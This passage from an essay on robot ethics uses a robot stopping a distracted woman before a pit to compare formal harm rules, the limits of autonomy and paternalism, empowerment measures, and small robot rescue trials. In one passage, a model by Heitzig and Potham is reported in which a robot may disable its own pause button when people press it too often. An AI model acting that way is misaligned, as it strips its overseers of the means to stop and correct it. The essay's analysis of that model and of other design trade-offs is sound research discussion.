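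A constraint with a threshold forbids the robot from causing harm unless doing so prevents much more harm. The robot may hit her if the designer requires it to prevent at least twice the harm it causes, but not if the designer requires three times, because the harm prevented (10) is 2.5 times the harm caused (4). *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) adds a similar margin to double effect by requiring the net good to exceed some positive amount, $\gamma$. The net good at the pit is 6, so hitting her meets this condition if $\gamma$ is less than 6. The threshold can also depend on how the harm comes about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a non-absolute version of double effect, in which a reason good enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not justify it as a means.

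Critics call any such number arbitrary, and a small error in the robot's estimates can reverse its decision. But the rival rules also set a number. Minimising total harm sets the required ratio of harm prevented to harm caused at 1, and giving non-maleficence strict priority makes it infinite.

### Hurting her and hurting someone else

*Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) defends non-maleficence as a basic principle for robots, especially in health care. Its argument starts from the Partnership Principle, under which a person may work with an autonomous robot only if she knows or reasonably believes that it will not violate her own moral or legal obligations. A nurse who must not harm patients, for example, cannot escape that duty by giving the task to a robot.

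They argue that a robot must treat each human being as an independent entity and may not harm one person to protect many others, for example by killing one to save five. They also give more weight to causing harm than to allowing it, and object that Asimov's First Law blurs the difference between avoiding harm and providing aid.

This argument is about making one person suffer for another's benefit. At the pit, the same woman gets the bruise and avoids the fall, so respect for separate persons gives the robot no reason to let her fall. Hutler and colleagues reason similarly that a surgical robot must recognise an incision as acceptable within an operation, although accidentally nicking an artery remains unacceptable. They also deny that a robot vacuum cleaner harms someone when it bumps her toe, but a shop robot that knocks away an elderly person's walker may seriously injure her.

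A designer could therefore classify a gentle block as harmless and a hard shove as harm. But if the designer can relabel any useful injury as harmless, the rule against causing harm no longer constrains the design. A surgical incision is acceptable because it is part of a procedure for the patient's benefit, normally with her consent. The collision is also for the woman's benefit, but she has not agreed to it. Hutler and colleagues think non-maleficence is a reason to avoid risky surgery to save a limb if failure could leave the patient worse off. Similarly, if the woman might have stopped before the pit by herself, the collision could leave her worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

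Now suppose the robot can stop her harmlessly by standing in her way, but can get there in time only by running over a worker's foot. His injury also scores 4. Minimising total harm permits this, as does a constraint with a ratio of 2, but strict priority for non-maleficence forbids it. Double effect permits it because the injury does not help the rescue and is therefore a side effect.

If the collision counts as the bad effect, the doctrine of double effect forbids the robot to hit the woman but allows it to injure the worker, who gains nothing. This result is difficult to defend. A supporter could answer that the ban on harmful means exists to stop people from using one person for another's benefit, and that nobody is using the woman this way. A designer who accepts that answer should apply the ban only to harm suffered by someone other than the person rescued.

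### The conditions in formal terms

The do-no-harm rule in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* counts a bad fact as caused if one of the robot's actions produced it. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, use a counterfactual test. Let $\pi$ be a plan that ends in state $s_\pi$, and let $u(f)$ be the value of fact $f$. The plan passes if, for every fact $f$ and every plan $\pi'$ that replaces some of its actions with doing nothing,

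$$\big(s_\pi \models f \;\wedge\; u(f) < 0\big) \;\Rightarrow\; s_{\pi'} \models f$$

The test requires that every bad fact in the final outcome would still be there whichever actions the robot left out. At the pit, the robot may stand still but may not hit her, which is the same result as under the simpler rule.

The test has to consider combinations of actions. If two actions would each cause the same injury, the injury still happens when either one is left out, so the test must leave out both to show that the robot was responsible. A plan with 10 actions has 1,024 such combinations, and one with 30 has more than a billion. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking the rule is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. A robot that chooses among a few short manoeuvres can still check every combination.

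The test also checks only the final state. A bump is over by then, so the test may miss it unless the designer records it as a fact that stays true.

Lindner and colleagues also formalise both clauses of the First Law. Under their "Asimovian" principle, a plan is permissible only if no other plan would avoid any of the bad facts in its final state. In the pit example, this rules out every plan. The robot may not hit the person, because standing still would avoid the bruise, and it may not stand still, because hitting her would avoid the fall. They find the same deadlock in trolley problems, where someone must choose between one death and five. The non-inaction principle avoids this deadlock by comparing how serious the harms are.

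Their version of double effect has five conditions:

1. No action in the plan is inherently bad.
2. At least one of the robot's goals is good.
3. None of its goals is bad.
4. No bad fact is a means to a goal.
5. The total value of the final state is positive.

To test the fourth condition, the program deletes a bad effect from the robot's actions and runs the plan again. If the plan no longer achieves the goal, the effect was a means. For the fifth condition, the designer has to give the woman's safety a positive value as well as recording the harms. Otherwise, the best result at the pit would be −4, and no rescue could meet the condition.

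### The smart home that kept people in a fire

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher describe how a similar set of conditions failed in a program that runs a smart home. There is a fire at night. The program can switch on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. People will leave only if the program attempts an evacuation and they can see the way out. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and the lights being on a value of −1, to represent the electricity used.

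Doing both would save everyone, for a total of 9. The program still rejects it because of the condition about means, which forbids any pair of consequences $x$ and $y$ such that

$$x \leadsto y \quad \text{and} \quad u(x) < 0 < u(y)$$

Here $x \leadsto y$ means that both consequences occur and $y$ would not have occurred without $x$. If the lights are off, people cannot see to leave, so they are not safe. The lights being on is therefore a means to safety, and because it also has a negative value, the program may not use it. In daylight the problem disappears, because people can see without the lights.

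People would stay in the burning house even if the lesser harm had a value of −0.001, because the condition depends only on whether a value is negative. The example also breaks the condition that no intended consequence may have a negative value, because the designers listed the lights being on as an intended consequence.

The team that built the program could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a later consequence of the lights being on, so that the −1 belongs to the electricity use, which does not help anyone see. They warn that many people could have read and approved the original example without noticing the fault.

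The same choice decides whether the robot may hit the woman. Suppose the designer gives the collision a value of −4 and her safety a value of 10. Without the collision she would keep walking and fall, so the collision is a forbidden means. But the designer could model the same collision, with the same effects on the woman, by giving the contact a value of 0 and the resulting bruise a value of −4. The contact would stop her even without the bruise, so the robot may proceed.

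Splitting an event in this way can excuse too much, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. In one trolley case, the only way to stop a runaway tram from killing five people is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Lindner and colleagues represent the man being dead on the track as a single bad fact, which makes his death a means to saving the five. If they had recorded his presence on the track and his death separately, his death would have counted as a side effect. Their rule would then forbid the push only because they had marked pushing as inherently bad.

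A designer needs a reason to model the contact and the injury separately. One practical test is whether the same contact could stop the person without injuring her. A slow robot with a padded front could stop many walkers without injuring them, and its builders could measure how often it succeeds. A man's body, by contrast, cannot stop a tram without being crushed. This test favours modelling a gentle block as a contact and a separate possible injury, and a violent shove as one harmful event.

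### Harm compared with what would have happened

A robot can seldom be certain that a person will fall. If the woman might have stopped unaided, the designer also needs to know how often contact would leave her worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure this by comparing her outcome with what would have happened under a default action. In simplified notation, let $U_a$ be how well she fares if the robot takes action $a$, and $U_{\bar a}$ how well she would fare, in the same circumstances, under the default $\bar a$. The expected harm and benefit of $a$ are

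$$h(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\, U_{\bar a} - U_a\}\big], \qquad b(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\, U_a - U_{\bar a}\}\big]$$

Suppose she has a 0.2 chance of stopping by herself, and contact always prevents the fall. By default, the robot carries on with its errand.

| If the robot carries on, she | Chance | Outcome if it carries on | Outcome with contact | Effect of contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
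| Stops by herself | 0.2 | 0 | −4 | Harm of 4 |
| Falls | 0.8 | −10 | −4 | Benefit of 6 |

The expected harm is $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ and the expected benefit is $0.8 \times 6 = 4.8$. The difference is 4, which equals the improvement in her average outcome from −8 to −4. Richens and colleagues prove that the two calculations always agree.

Measuring harm and benefit separately can distinguish between robots that have the same average outcome. Suppose two robots both hit everyone they try to save, and 5 per cent of those people still fall. Robot A hits too gently to stop people who would have fallen anyway, whereas Robot B hits too hard and knocks in people who would have stopped. Their accident records look the same, and the average outcome for both is −4.5.

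| | People left worse off | Expected harm | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 25% | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Robot B | 20% | 1.3 | 4.8 |

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate, the share of people worse off under one action than under another, and a harm value, their expected loss. Here the two measures rank the robots differently. Robot A leaves more people worse off, because it bruises people it then fails to save, but Robot B does more harm overall. Reporting only the harm rate would make Robot B look safer, even though it knocks people into pits.

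Nobody can observe what a person would have done if the robot had kept away, but a builder can estimate it by simulating each walk twice, with and without contact, while keeping the walker's speed and attention the same. Learning from outcomes alone is not a reliable substitute. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any system that scores only actions and outcomes would choose needlessly harmful actions after some change in its environment.

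### When standing still counts as harm

Harm is measured against the robot's default action, so changing the default can turn an omission into a harm. Suppose the owner has posted the robot to guard the pit, so that its default is to stop people instead of carrying on with an errand. Standing still then causes an expected harm of 4.8 and a benefit of 0.8, which are the figures for contact with harm and benefit swapped.

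Richens and colleagues illustrate this point with golf clubs. Alice does not harm Bob by deciding not to give him a set, but she does harm him if she is a shop assistant and keeps clubs he has paid for. Hutler and colleagues similarly hold that if a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient, it causes the resulting infection, because removing the sponge was part of its task. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for tracing responsibility in systems of several AI agents, represents an omission as the absence of an action that somebody had a duty to take.

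All these accounts require settling what the robot ought to do before its inaction counts as harm, so they cannot show that a robot on an errand has a duty to rescue. Philosophers also still debate whether omissions are causes, as *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) notes, although its logic allows them to be.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts counterfactual accounts of harm with causal ones, which require the decision to be a cause of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a causal account that uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. On this account, an action harms someone if her outcome is below that level and taking the action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. The action strictly harms her if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to a worse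 outcome.

Their main example resembles the collision. A self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring Bob, the driver. Hitting the other car would have injured him more severely. Beckers and colleagues hold that if the car's only alternative was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have avoided both crashes. If he is right, the car did strictly harm him.

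At the pit, let being unhurt have a value of 1, a bruise 0.6 and a fall 0, and suppose the woman would certainly have fallen without the collision. The definition can still count the collision as causing a bruise rather than no injury, because it can hold fixed something that actually happened, in this case that she did not fall. The collision then harms her if the default is being unhurt, but does not strictly harm her. If a shout would have stopped her, driving into her without warning is strict harm.

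| Default level | Hitting her | Standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurt (1) | Harm, but not strict harm | Strict harm |
| Bruised (0.6) | No harm | Strict harm |
| Fallen (0) | No harm | No harm |

No single default makes hitting her harmful and standing still harmless. If a bruise is worse than the default, a fall is even worse, and standing still causes the fall when the robot could have prevented it. This account therefore cannot give a designer a strict ban on causing harm that also permits standing by. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls a definition of this kind an appealing starting point for safety requirements. A requirement that limited harm in this sense could count against a robot that fails to rescue someone.

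Beckers and colleagues object that, on Richens's definition, a default action can never cause harm. If a guard robot's default is to block people and it breaks a woman's hip doing so, it has apparently not harmed her. Simply comparing outcomes also fails when something else would have caused the same result. A robot that pushes a woman into a pit she was about to fall into anyway has surely harmed her. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by measuring only the direct effect of the action, but Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to include lets the modeller tailor the answer. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers's causal account is too hard to compute for all but simple models and sometimes finds harm where there is none.

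### Combining the two duties

Richens and colleagues combine avoiding harm with helping people by subtracting a penalty for expected harm from the expected outcome:

$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_a] - \lambda\, h(a)$$

$\lambda$ sets how much extra weight the harm receives. With the figures above, hitting the woman scores $-4 - 0.8\lambda$ and carrying on scores $-8$, so the robot hits her if $\lambda$ is below 5. At $\lambda = 10$, it would hit her only if her chance of stopping unaided was below 12 per cent.

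The penalty can also protect the worker. Running over his foot does him 4 units of harm and brings him no benefit, so the rescue scores $-4 - 4\lambda$ and is better than carrying on only if $\lambda$ is below 1. Any value between 1 and 5 therefore lets the robot hit the woman to save her but not injure the worker to do so. This works only if the robot calculates harm for each person separately and then adds up the results. If it compares everyone's combined outcomes instead, the woman's rescue offsets the worker's injury and the penalty no longer protects him.

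Another approach is to limit the harm a system may cause. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) does this for software that helps experts make predictions, by searching for settings that keep the average harm below a bound chosen by the user. For the robot, a limit of 1 would permit contact with the woman (harm 0.8) but forbid injuring the worker (harm 4).

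| Rule | Hit the woman? | Injure the worker? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total harm | Yes | Yes | One person can suffer for another's rescue |
| Strict priority for non-maleficence | No | No | She may fall because the robot will not bruise her |
| Strict priority for non-inaction | Yes | Yes | A small gain for her outweighs any injury to him |
| Harm penalty with $\lambda = 2$ | Yes | No | The designer must choose $\lambda$ and estimate what each person would have done |
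| Limit of 1 on expected harm | Yes | No | The limit stays the same however many lives a rescue would save |
| Ratio of 2 between harm prevented and caused | Yes | Yes | Protecting the worker needs a separate rule |

*The woman has a 0.8 chance of falling if the robot carries on, and either rescue would certainly prevent it.*

The harm penalty is the most attractive formula, but a ratio is easier to explain and check. A builder could use one to add the missing rule to the earlier scope statement:

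The robot may make contact with the person it is protecting only if (1) a warning has failed or would be useless, (2) the harm it expects to prevent is at least twice the harm it expects the contact to cause, and (3) no gentler available action would protect her equally well. In condition 2, the injury from the hazard counts in full, even if she might have stopped by herself. The robot must not injure anyone else to reach her.

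The requirement to warn people who can hear also makes the required ratio easier to reach, because someone who keeps walking after a warning is much more likely to fall. In the earlier example with a noisy street, immediate contact reduced the chance of a fall from 0.8 to 0.05. It prevented 7.5 units of harm and caused 4, a ratio of about 1.9, which is too low. If a woman who ignores a warning is certain to fall without contact, and contact still leaves a 0.05 chance of a fall, it prevents 9.5 units of harm and causes the same 4. The ratio is then about 2.4, so the robot may make contact.

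The rule can still leave a frail person in danger. If contact would cause her 6 units of harm, the ratio is only 1.7 even when she is certain to fall, and the robot has to let her fall. But frailty also makes falls worse, so a designer who raises the harm score for contact should also raise the score for the fall. If the fall scores 12 or more, the robot is allowed to save her.

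## When the person accepts the risk or refuses help

The contact rule assumes that the woman would prefer a bruise to a fall. Most people would, but some go towards danger on purpose. An older man climbs his stairs although he might slip, because he prefers that risk to having somebody watch him. A climber starts up a rock face. A maintenance worker enters the fenced area around live equipment because it is her job and she has trained for it. A robot that always minimised physical harm would try to stop all three.

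It would also have to keep stopping them. Suppose the man uses his stairs ten times a day, and each trip carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious fall. That is far below the 1 in 100 threshold in the scope statement, so a robot that judges each trip separately would leave him alone. But over a year, his chance of a serious fall is about 31 per cent. A robot that planned a year ahead would have good grounds under the same rule to keep him downstairs permanently.

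Weld and Etzioni expected users to find a vigilant agent annoying, but restraint is a more serious problem. The literature review *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) quotes a 2012 warning by Sharkey and Sharkey that restraining people to keep them from harm could be a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics".

### The case for letting people take risks

A 2017 essay in The Conversation argues that Asimov's laws suit a care robot only if its main purpose is to keep someone safe. Often its purpose is to help an older person keep running her own life, and then the robot has to let her take some risks. Falls are an everyday hazard after 65, but a person can rationally prefer living with the after-effects of a fall to living with heavy monitoring and protection from every danger. A robot that accepts her decision and lets her take a steep walk breaks the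 First Law.

The essay limits this freedom to competent adults and to decisions that lead only to minor injury. The second limit is hard to apply, because nobody can tell before a steep walk whether a fall would graze a knee or break a hip. It is probably also too strict, since few people think a passer-by may drag the climber off the rock, even though she risks death. A severe risk is a reason to make sure she understands it, but her decision still counts once she does.

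People who live and work with care robots seem to think a robot should respect a refusal, at least when the harm is mild. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports what residents, relatives and other groups thought a robot should do when a resident refuses to go to a therapy session. Every group put the resident's autonomy ahead of care, though all except the residents also wanted the robot to encourage him before it accepted his refusal. But missing a session causes harm slowly, and in a different case one participant held that "safety comes first". The answers support a right to refuse help with one's health, but they do not show that autonomy generally outranks safety.

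One reply to The Conversation's argument is that many people in danger have not accepted the risk. The woman looking at her phone has not considered whether her route is worth the risk of falling into the hole, and a toddler beside a canal is too young to make that kind of judgment.

### Mill's unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill described a man starting to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time for anyone to warn him. Mill held that an official, or anyone else, may pull him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty means doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall into the water. Where harm is possible but not certain, Mill thought that only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and then let him cross. Mill made exceptions for children, the delirious and people too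 excited or absorbed to think properly.

If the woman has not seen the hole, the robot may stop her without being certain that she will fall, provided that it delays her only long enough to tell her about the hole. Read literally, Mill's demand for certainty would rule this out, because a robot's predictions are never certain. But his reason for the demand concerns motives, and only someone who knows about a danger can have a motive for accepting it. Stopping the woman before she knows about the hole therefore overrides no judgement of hers, whether her chance of falling is 100 per cent or 40. Philosophers call this soft paternalism, as opposed to hard paternalism, which would keep blocking her after she knew.

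Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, reach a similar result through logic. They treat an action as a conditional plan. A woman wants to reach the bus stop across the street ($W$), and she will cross ($X$) if no dangerous car is coming ($\neg D$):

$$W \wedge \neg D \Rightarrow X$$

Pulling her off an empty street interferes with this plan and violates her autonomy. If a car is coming that she has not noticed, and she cannot hear a shout, pulling her back does not conflict with her plan. The rescuer's plan applies only when $D$ is true and hers applies only when $D$ is false, so the two can never apply at the same moment. The climber's plan has no such condition. She means to climb even though she might fall, so hauling her down does conflict with her plan.

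The robot still has to guess the condition in the person's plan correctly. Hooker and Kim also hold that interfering with behaviour that has no coherent rationale does not violate autonomy. That fits a sleepwalker, but a designer who thought climbing irrational could use it to excuse stopping every climber. It is safer to design the robot to accept a person's reason even when it seems strange.

### Five checks before stopping someone

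A designer can turn these arguments into five questions for the robot to work through.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does she know of the hazard? | Continue down the list | Tell her |
| Is she competent to decide? | Continue | Keep her back gently and fetch someone responsible for her |
| Is her choice voluntary? | Continue | Offer her a way out and call for help |
| Is she the only person at risk? | Stay out | Protect the others, because her consent does not cover them |
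| Is there time to ask? | Ask or warn before touching her | Stop her under the contact rule, then explain |

When the robot is unsure what the person knows or wants, the right action depends on how much time is left. If she is one step from the hole and the robot cannot tell whether she has seen it, the robot should stop her. A mistaken block delays her briefly and may bruise her, but she can walk on afterwards.

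Knowledge is the easiest thing to establish, because the robot can supply it. A warning also tests whether she knew already, but the result is ambiguous. Take the woman who is still walking straight at 3 m from the pit and has a 36 per cent chance of not having seen it. The robot shouts. Suppose this stops 60 per cent of people who are unaware, while people who have seen the pit walk on as before. If she keeps walking, the chance that she is unaware falls to 18 per cent:

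$$\frac{0.36 \times 0.4}{0.36 \times 0.4 + 0.64} \approx 0.18$$

That is still well above the 2.1 per cent threshold for blocking a sturdy person, so the robot would drive in front of her. In about four cases out of five it would be obstructing someone who knew what she was doing. That threshold allowed 20 units for a needless block, which covered only the possible bump. If the designer also counts the wrong of obstructing an informed person, and sets the total above about 214 units, roughly a fifth of the figure for a fall, the robot holds back. It is much better for the robot to get an answer from her, because a wave or "I've seen it" is better evidence than any calculation from her footsteps.

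Competence is harder to judge, and a delivery robot cannot assess it in five seconds. It should presume that adults are competent unless it has specific evidence to the contrary, such as staggering or obvious confusion, and it should not treat old age as evidence. Someone with mild dementia may be able to decide to take a steep walk but unable to judge traffic, so a care robot needs instructions from people who know her. Someone who appears to be about to end her own life may fully understand the danger. But such crises often pass, and the robot cannot assess her state of mind, so it should keep her from the hazard if it can do so gently, and it should bring a person to her at once.

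A choice can also be informed and competent without being free. A worker whose supervisor orders her into a tank without breathing equipment may go in because she fears losing her job. The robot cannot investigate her reasons, but it can tell the site's safety officer. The trained worker in the fenced area is different if the site has issued her a permit, which the robot can look up. Asimov's radiation station needed a check like this instead of robots whose First Law lacked the inaction clause.

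People can consent to some interference in advance. Hooker and Kim hold that someone who gives informed consent to interference under stated conditions makes an exception for it in her own plans, so interfering under those conditions does not violate her autonomy. For example, a resident might ask her robot to keep her away from the cooker at night. Hooker and Kim require that she understand what will follow and have had a realistic alternative to agreeing.

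A robot needs a separate rule for a person who does not respond. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) gives an example from ALMI, an assistive robot. One of its rules required the robot to call emergency support when it found the user on the floor, but prohibited the call if she did not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot could have left her lying there. The developers revised the rule to allow a call for an unresponsive user, so the robot has to ask "Are you okay?" and detect whether she responds. A smoke alarm takes priority over her refusal. The revised rule still leaves a gap, since a person who has hit her head may say she is fine when she is not.

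Telling other people about a risk is a milder response than blocking the person, but it can still harm them. The Conversation's essay holds that respecting a competent adult's risky decision includes not informing others about it. Hooker and Kim disagree, using the case of a patient who refuses medication that would make him more comfortable. They argue that notifying a supervisor does not in itself violate his autonomy, because his wish for privacy is a preference, not a plan of action. It becomes a violation if he loses privileges he planned to use because of the report and never consented to that. This seems too narrow for life at home. If a robot reports every steep walk to a woman's daughter, and the daughter nags her until she gives up walking, she has lost her walks even though nobody blocked her way. The owner and the robot's supplier should agree in advance on what the robot will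 report.

### Replacing the laws with empowerment

The five checks need a lot of information about the person. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposed a measure that needs much less. Salge and Polani doubt that robots can reliably interpret a word like "harm", so their robot protects a person's ability to affect the world instead.

Her empowerment in situation $r$ is the greatest amount of information that her possible actions over the next $n$ steps can carry about what she perceives at the end of them:

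$$E(r) = \max_{p(a)} \; I\big(A_t, \ldots, A_{t+n-1};\; S_{t+n} \mid r\big)$$

$A$ stands for her actions and $S$ for what she perceives. $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. The maximum is taken over every probability distribution $p(a)$ she could use to choose her actions. When each sequence of actions has one predictable result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can bring about.

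| Her situation | Results she can choose between | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurt and free to walk about | 16 | 4 bits |
| Pushed clear of a falling object, bruised and limping | 8 | 3 bits |
| Locked in a small room | 2 | 1 bit |
| Pinned under the object | 1 | 0 bits |

*Illustrative figures.*

The robot picks the action that leaves the person with the most empowerment. If an object is about to hit her, pushing her away leaves her with 3 bits and doing nothing leaves her with none, so the robot pushes. If nothing is falling, a push would reduce her empowerment by one bit, so the robot keeps its distance. *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans*, a Scientific American essay by one of the researchers, uses the falling object to make this point and contrasts the approach with the film *I, Robot*, in which robots confine people to protect them. Confinement destroys empowerment,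 so a robot that maximises empowerment has a reason not to confine people, which a robot that minimises injury lacks.

In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser blocks a person's way but cannot damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so that she can pass, and this result did not require a programmed rule about lasers. Blocking the beam helps only when she is close enough to use the gap, and her empowerment drops if the robot stands right beside her and gets in her way.

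However, the measure has a serious flaw in the pit example. Empowerment depends only on what a person could do, so a woman two steps from the pit keeps a high score until she falls, because she could still turn in any direction. The robot also has to predict her next steps and score the place where she will end up. It will then stop people whether or not they know about the danger. Salge and Polani explain that an empowerment-driven agent prefers to have the option of jumping off a cliff but does not jump. A robot that protects someone else's empowerment would let a stuntman keep that option, but would grab him as he jumped if it expected the landing to injure him.

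Empowerment also does not measure how much each option matters to the person. Suppose a fence would remove one of the woman's 16 results, the cliff path she loves. Her empowerment would drop from 4 bits to 3.91. Without the fence, she has some chance $p$ of a fall that leaves her with no empowerment, so her average is $4(1-p)$ bits. The robot would put up the fence if $p$ exceeded about 2.3 per cent, even though the path is where she most wants to be. It would not lock her in a room at that risk.

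Salge and Polani acknowledge several other limits. Computing empowerment becomes much slower as the number of possible actions and the time horizon grow. A short horizon is enough for a bullet or a pit, but not for something unpleasant now that pays off later. The robot also needs a model of what the person can perceive and do. The calculation fixes each sequence of actions at the start, so it leaves out the person's ability to react to later events, such as a shout. Finally, the designer has to weigh the person's empowerment against the robot's own. Salge and Polani reject strict priority for the person, since some tiny gain for the person would nearly always come before the robot's own empowerment. In a game that used a weighted sum instead, a computer-controlled companion first escaped its own death, while the player took minor damage, and then shot the player's attacker.

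Helping one person can also disadvantage others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to increase a user's empowerment in a grid of walls and movable boxes shared with a bystander. An assistant can clear the user's path by moving a box into the bystander's. Depending on the set-up, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated layouts. The check for other people at risk therefore has to cover the effects of the robot's own help.

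### Power to reach goals, and the means of self-harm

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that information alone does not show whether a person can achieve anything she might want. They measure her power by the goals within her reach. For each possible goal $g$, let $C_g$ be her chance of attaining it, reduced for delay and allowing for ordinary human mistakes. Her power in bits is then

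$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

They favour an exponent of 2, which gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. Their robot is also designed to avoid risk and inequality, so it tries hardest to prevent anyone from being left with very little power.

Heitzig and Potham predict that such a robot would weigh the power a person gains from having something dangerous against the power she might lose by hurting herself with it. It would give her the means to harm herself only if it believed she would most probably not do so, and it would be even more reluctant to give her the means to harm others. They present this as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis, but a small calculation shows how cautious the robot could be.

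Suppose unlocking a gate to the cliffs doubles the goals a woman can certainly reach from 8 to 16, which raises her power from 3 bits to 4. A disabling fall would leave her with 0. A robot that maximised her average power would unlock the gate if her chance of such a fall was below 25 per cent. With the settings for aversion to risk and inequality at 1, and looking only at her power at one later moment, Heitzig and Potham's robot minimises the average of $2^{-I}$ instead. It unlocks the gate only if

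$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times \tfrac{1}{16} < \tfrac{1}{8}$$

which means a chance below about 6.7 per cent.

Neither version takes her own view of the risk into account. The robot is designed to form no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, which protects people from a robot acting on a wrong belief about what they want. But if an expert climber on a hard route and a confused resident were equally likely to fall, it would keep the gate shut for both. Heitzig and Potham suggest that later versions could learn what people want, though at a cliff gate it would be quicker to ask.

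### Orders to stand back

When the robot approaches, the woman may tell it to go away. Heitzig and Potham's analysis gives the robot a reason to check that she means it. In one of their models, people give a mistaken order 10 per cent of the time, and the robot does best to ask for confirmation once and then obey. In another, the robot usually leaves its pause button working, but may disable it if people are too likely to press it or would lose too much help while the robot was paused. An older man who keeps pausing his robot carer could find that the button has stopped working. A builder should make the button independent of whatever the robot is trying to maximise.

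*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a user should be able to overrule a machine that refuses an order. The machine must justify its refusal. The user must then show that she has the authority to override it, and must accept liability for what follows. This is a position paper, so the list below is based on argument and examples, not tests.

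| Machine's reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

Slavkovik and colleagues let the user overrule protection of herself because the risk is hers to accept. Nearby workers have not accepted it, and she cannot accept it for them. One of their own examples is an exception to this rule. A blind owner tells her robot guide dog to go while a driver is running the red light. They say that she should have no power to insist, although the danger is mainly to her. The reason is the same as in the bridge case. She gave the order believing that the road was clear, so it does not show that she accepts the risk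 of being hit. If the robot had time to tell her about the driver and she still insisted, her order would be a real override.

Most of their examples concern orders to do something, such as fetching a beer for an owner who is an alcoholic. He can still get the beer himself if the robot refuses, whereas a robot that refuses to stand back stays in someone's way, which is more intrusive and needs a stronger justification. An order to stand back should therefore be easier to enforce than an order to help with something dangerous, and the person giving it should not need an owner's password, because it is her own body at risk.

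Only the endangered person can waive her protection. If a man tells the robot to stay away from a woman he is dragging towards the canal, his order does not release the robot from its duty to her, even if he owns the robot. Accepting liability is less useful here than Slavkovik and colleagues suggest. Nobody can negotiate it in five seconds, and a court might still hold the maker responsible for a badly designed robot even if the injured woman had told it to go away.

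A builder could add the following to the scope statement:

The robot must not physically stop a person who has shown that she knows of the hazard, unless (1) she is a child or shows clear signs that she cannot decide for herself, (2) there is specific evidence that someone is forcing her, or (3) her action endangers someone else. If she tells the robot to stand back before it has told her about the hazard, it must tell her at once, and may stay in her way only until she has had time to understand. The robot must not treat silence as a refusal of help.

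Under this rule, a surveyor who has come to inspect the pit can send the robot away with a few words. If she then slips and lies at the bottom without answering, her earlier refusal no longer applies, because she agreed to risk a fall but did not agree to go without an ambulance.

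## Trials with one person, two people and a competing task

A robot can follow a sound rule and still reach a person too late, or waste time choosing between two people. Only a few experiments have tested for such failures. Small robots stood in for people in the physical trials, and software characters did so in the simulations. The physical robots protected a single stand-in in every run their builders reported, but they did far worse when two were in danger at once. Simulated agents that stopped to help someone else often failed to save the person they had been sent to rescue.

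### One stand-in and a virtual hole

The first trials used e-pucks, the small wheeled robots for which Winfield and colleagues built their consequence engine. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres, and the hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. A tracking system gave the rescuer the hole's position and every other robot's position and heading. A second e-puck stood in for the human. It drove straight ahead at about 7 cm a second and turned aside when its infrared sensors detected an obstacle, but it could not sense the hole.

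The rescuer first drove to its goal alone. The direct route would have taken it into the hole, but the rescuer went round the hole every time. The team then sent the stand-in towards the hole while the rescuer drove to its goal. In a typical run, the rescuer left its route after 4 seconds, when the engine predicted the stand-in's fall, and cut the stand-in off about 1.6 seconds later. The stand-in turned away and missed the hole, and the rescuer continued to its goal. Every run ended this way, although the paper does not give the number of runs.

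The engine simulated the stand-in moving at a constant speed and heading, which real e-pucks maintain only roughly. But it restarted from the latest positions every half-second, so its errors shrank as the two robots approached each other. The rescue also depended on the stand-in's automatic swerve, whereas a woman looking at her phone might not swerve, or might swerve towards the hole.

### Two stand-ins at once

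Winfield's team then added a third e-puck as a second stand-in. Both stand-ins started the same distance from the hole, facing it. The rescuer had no rule for choosing between them. The team ran this trial 33 times.

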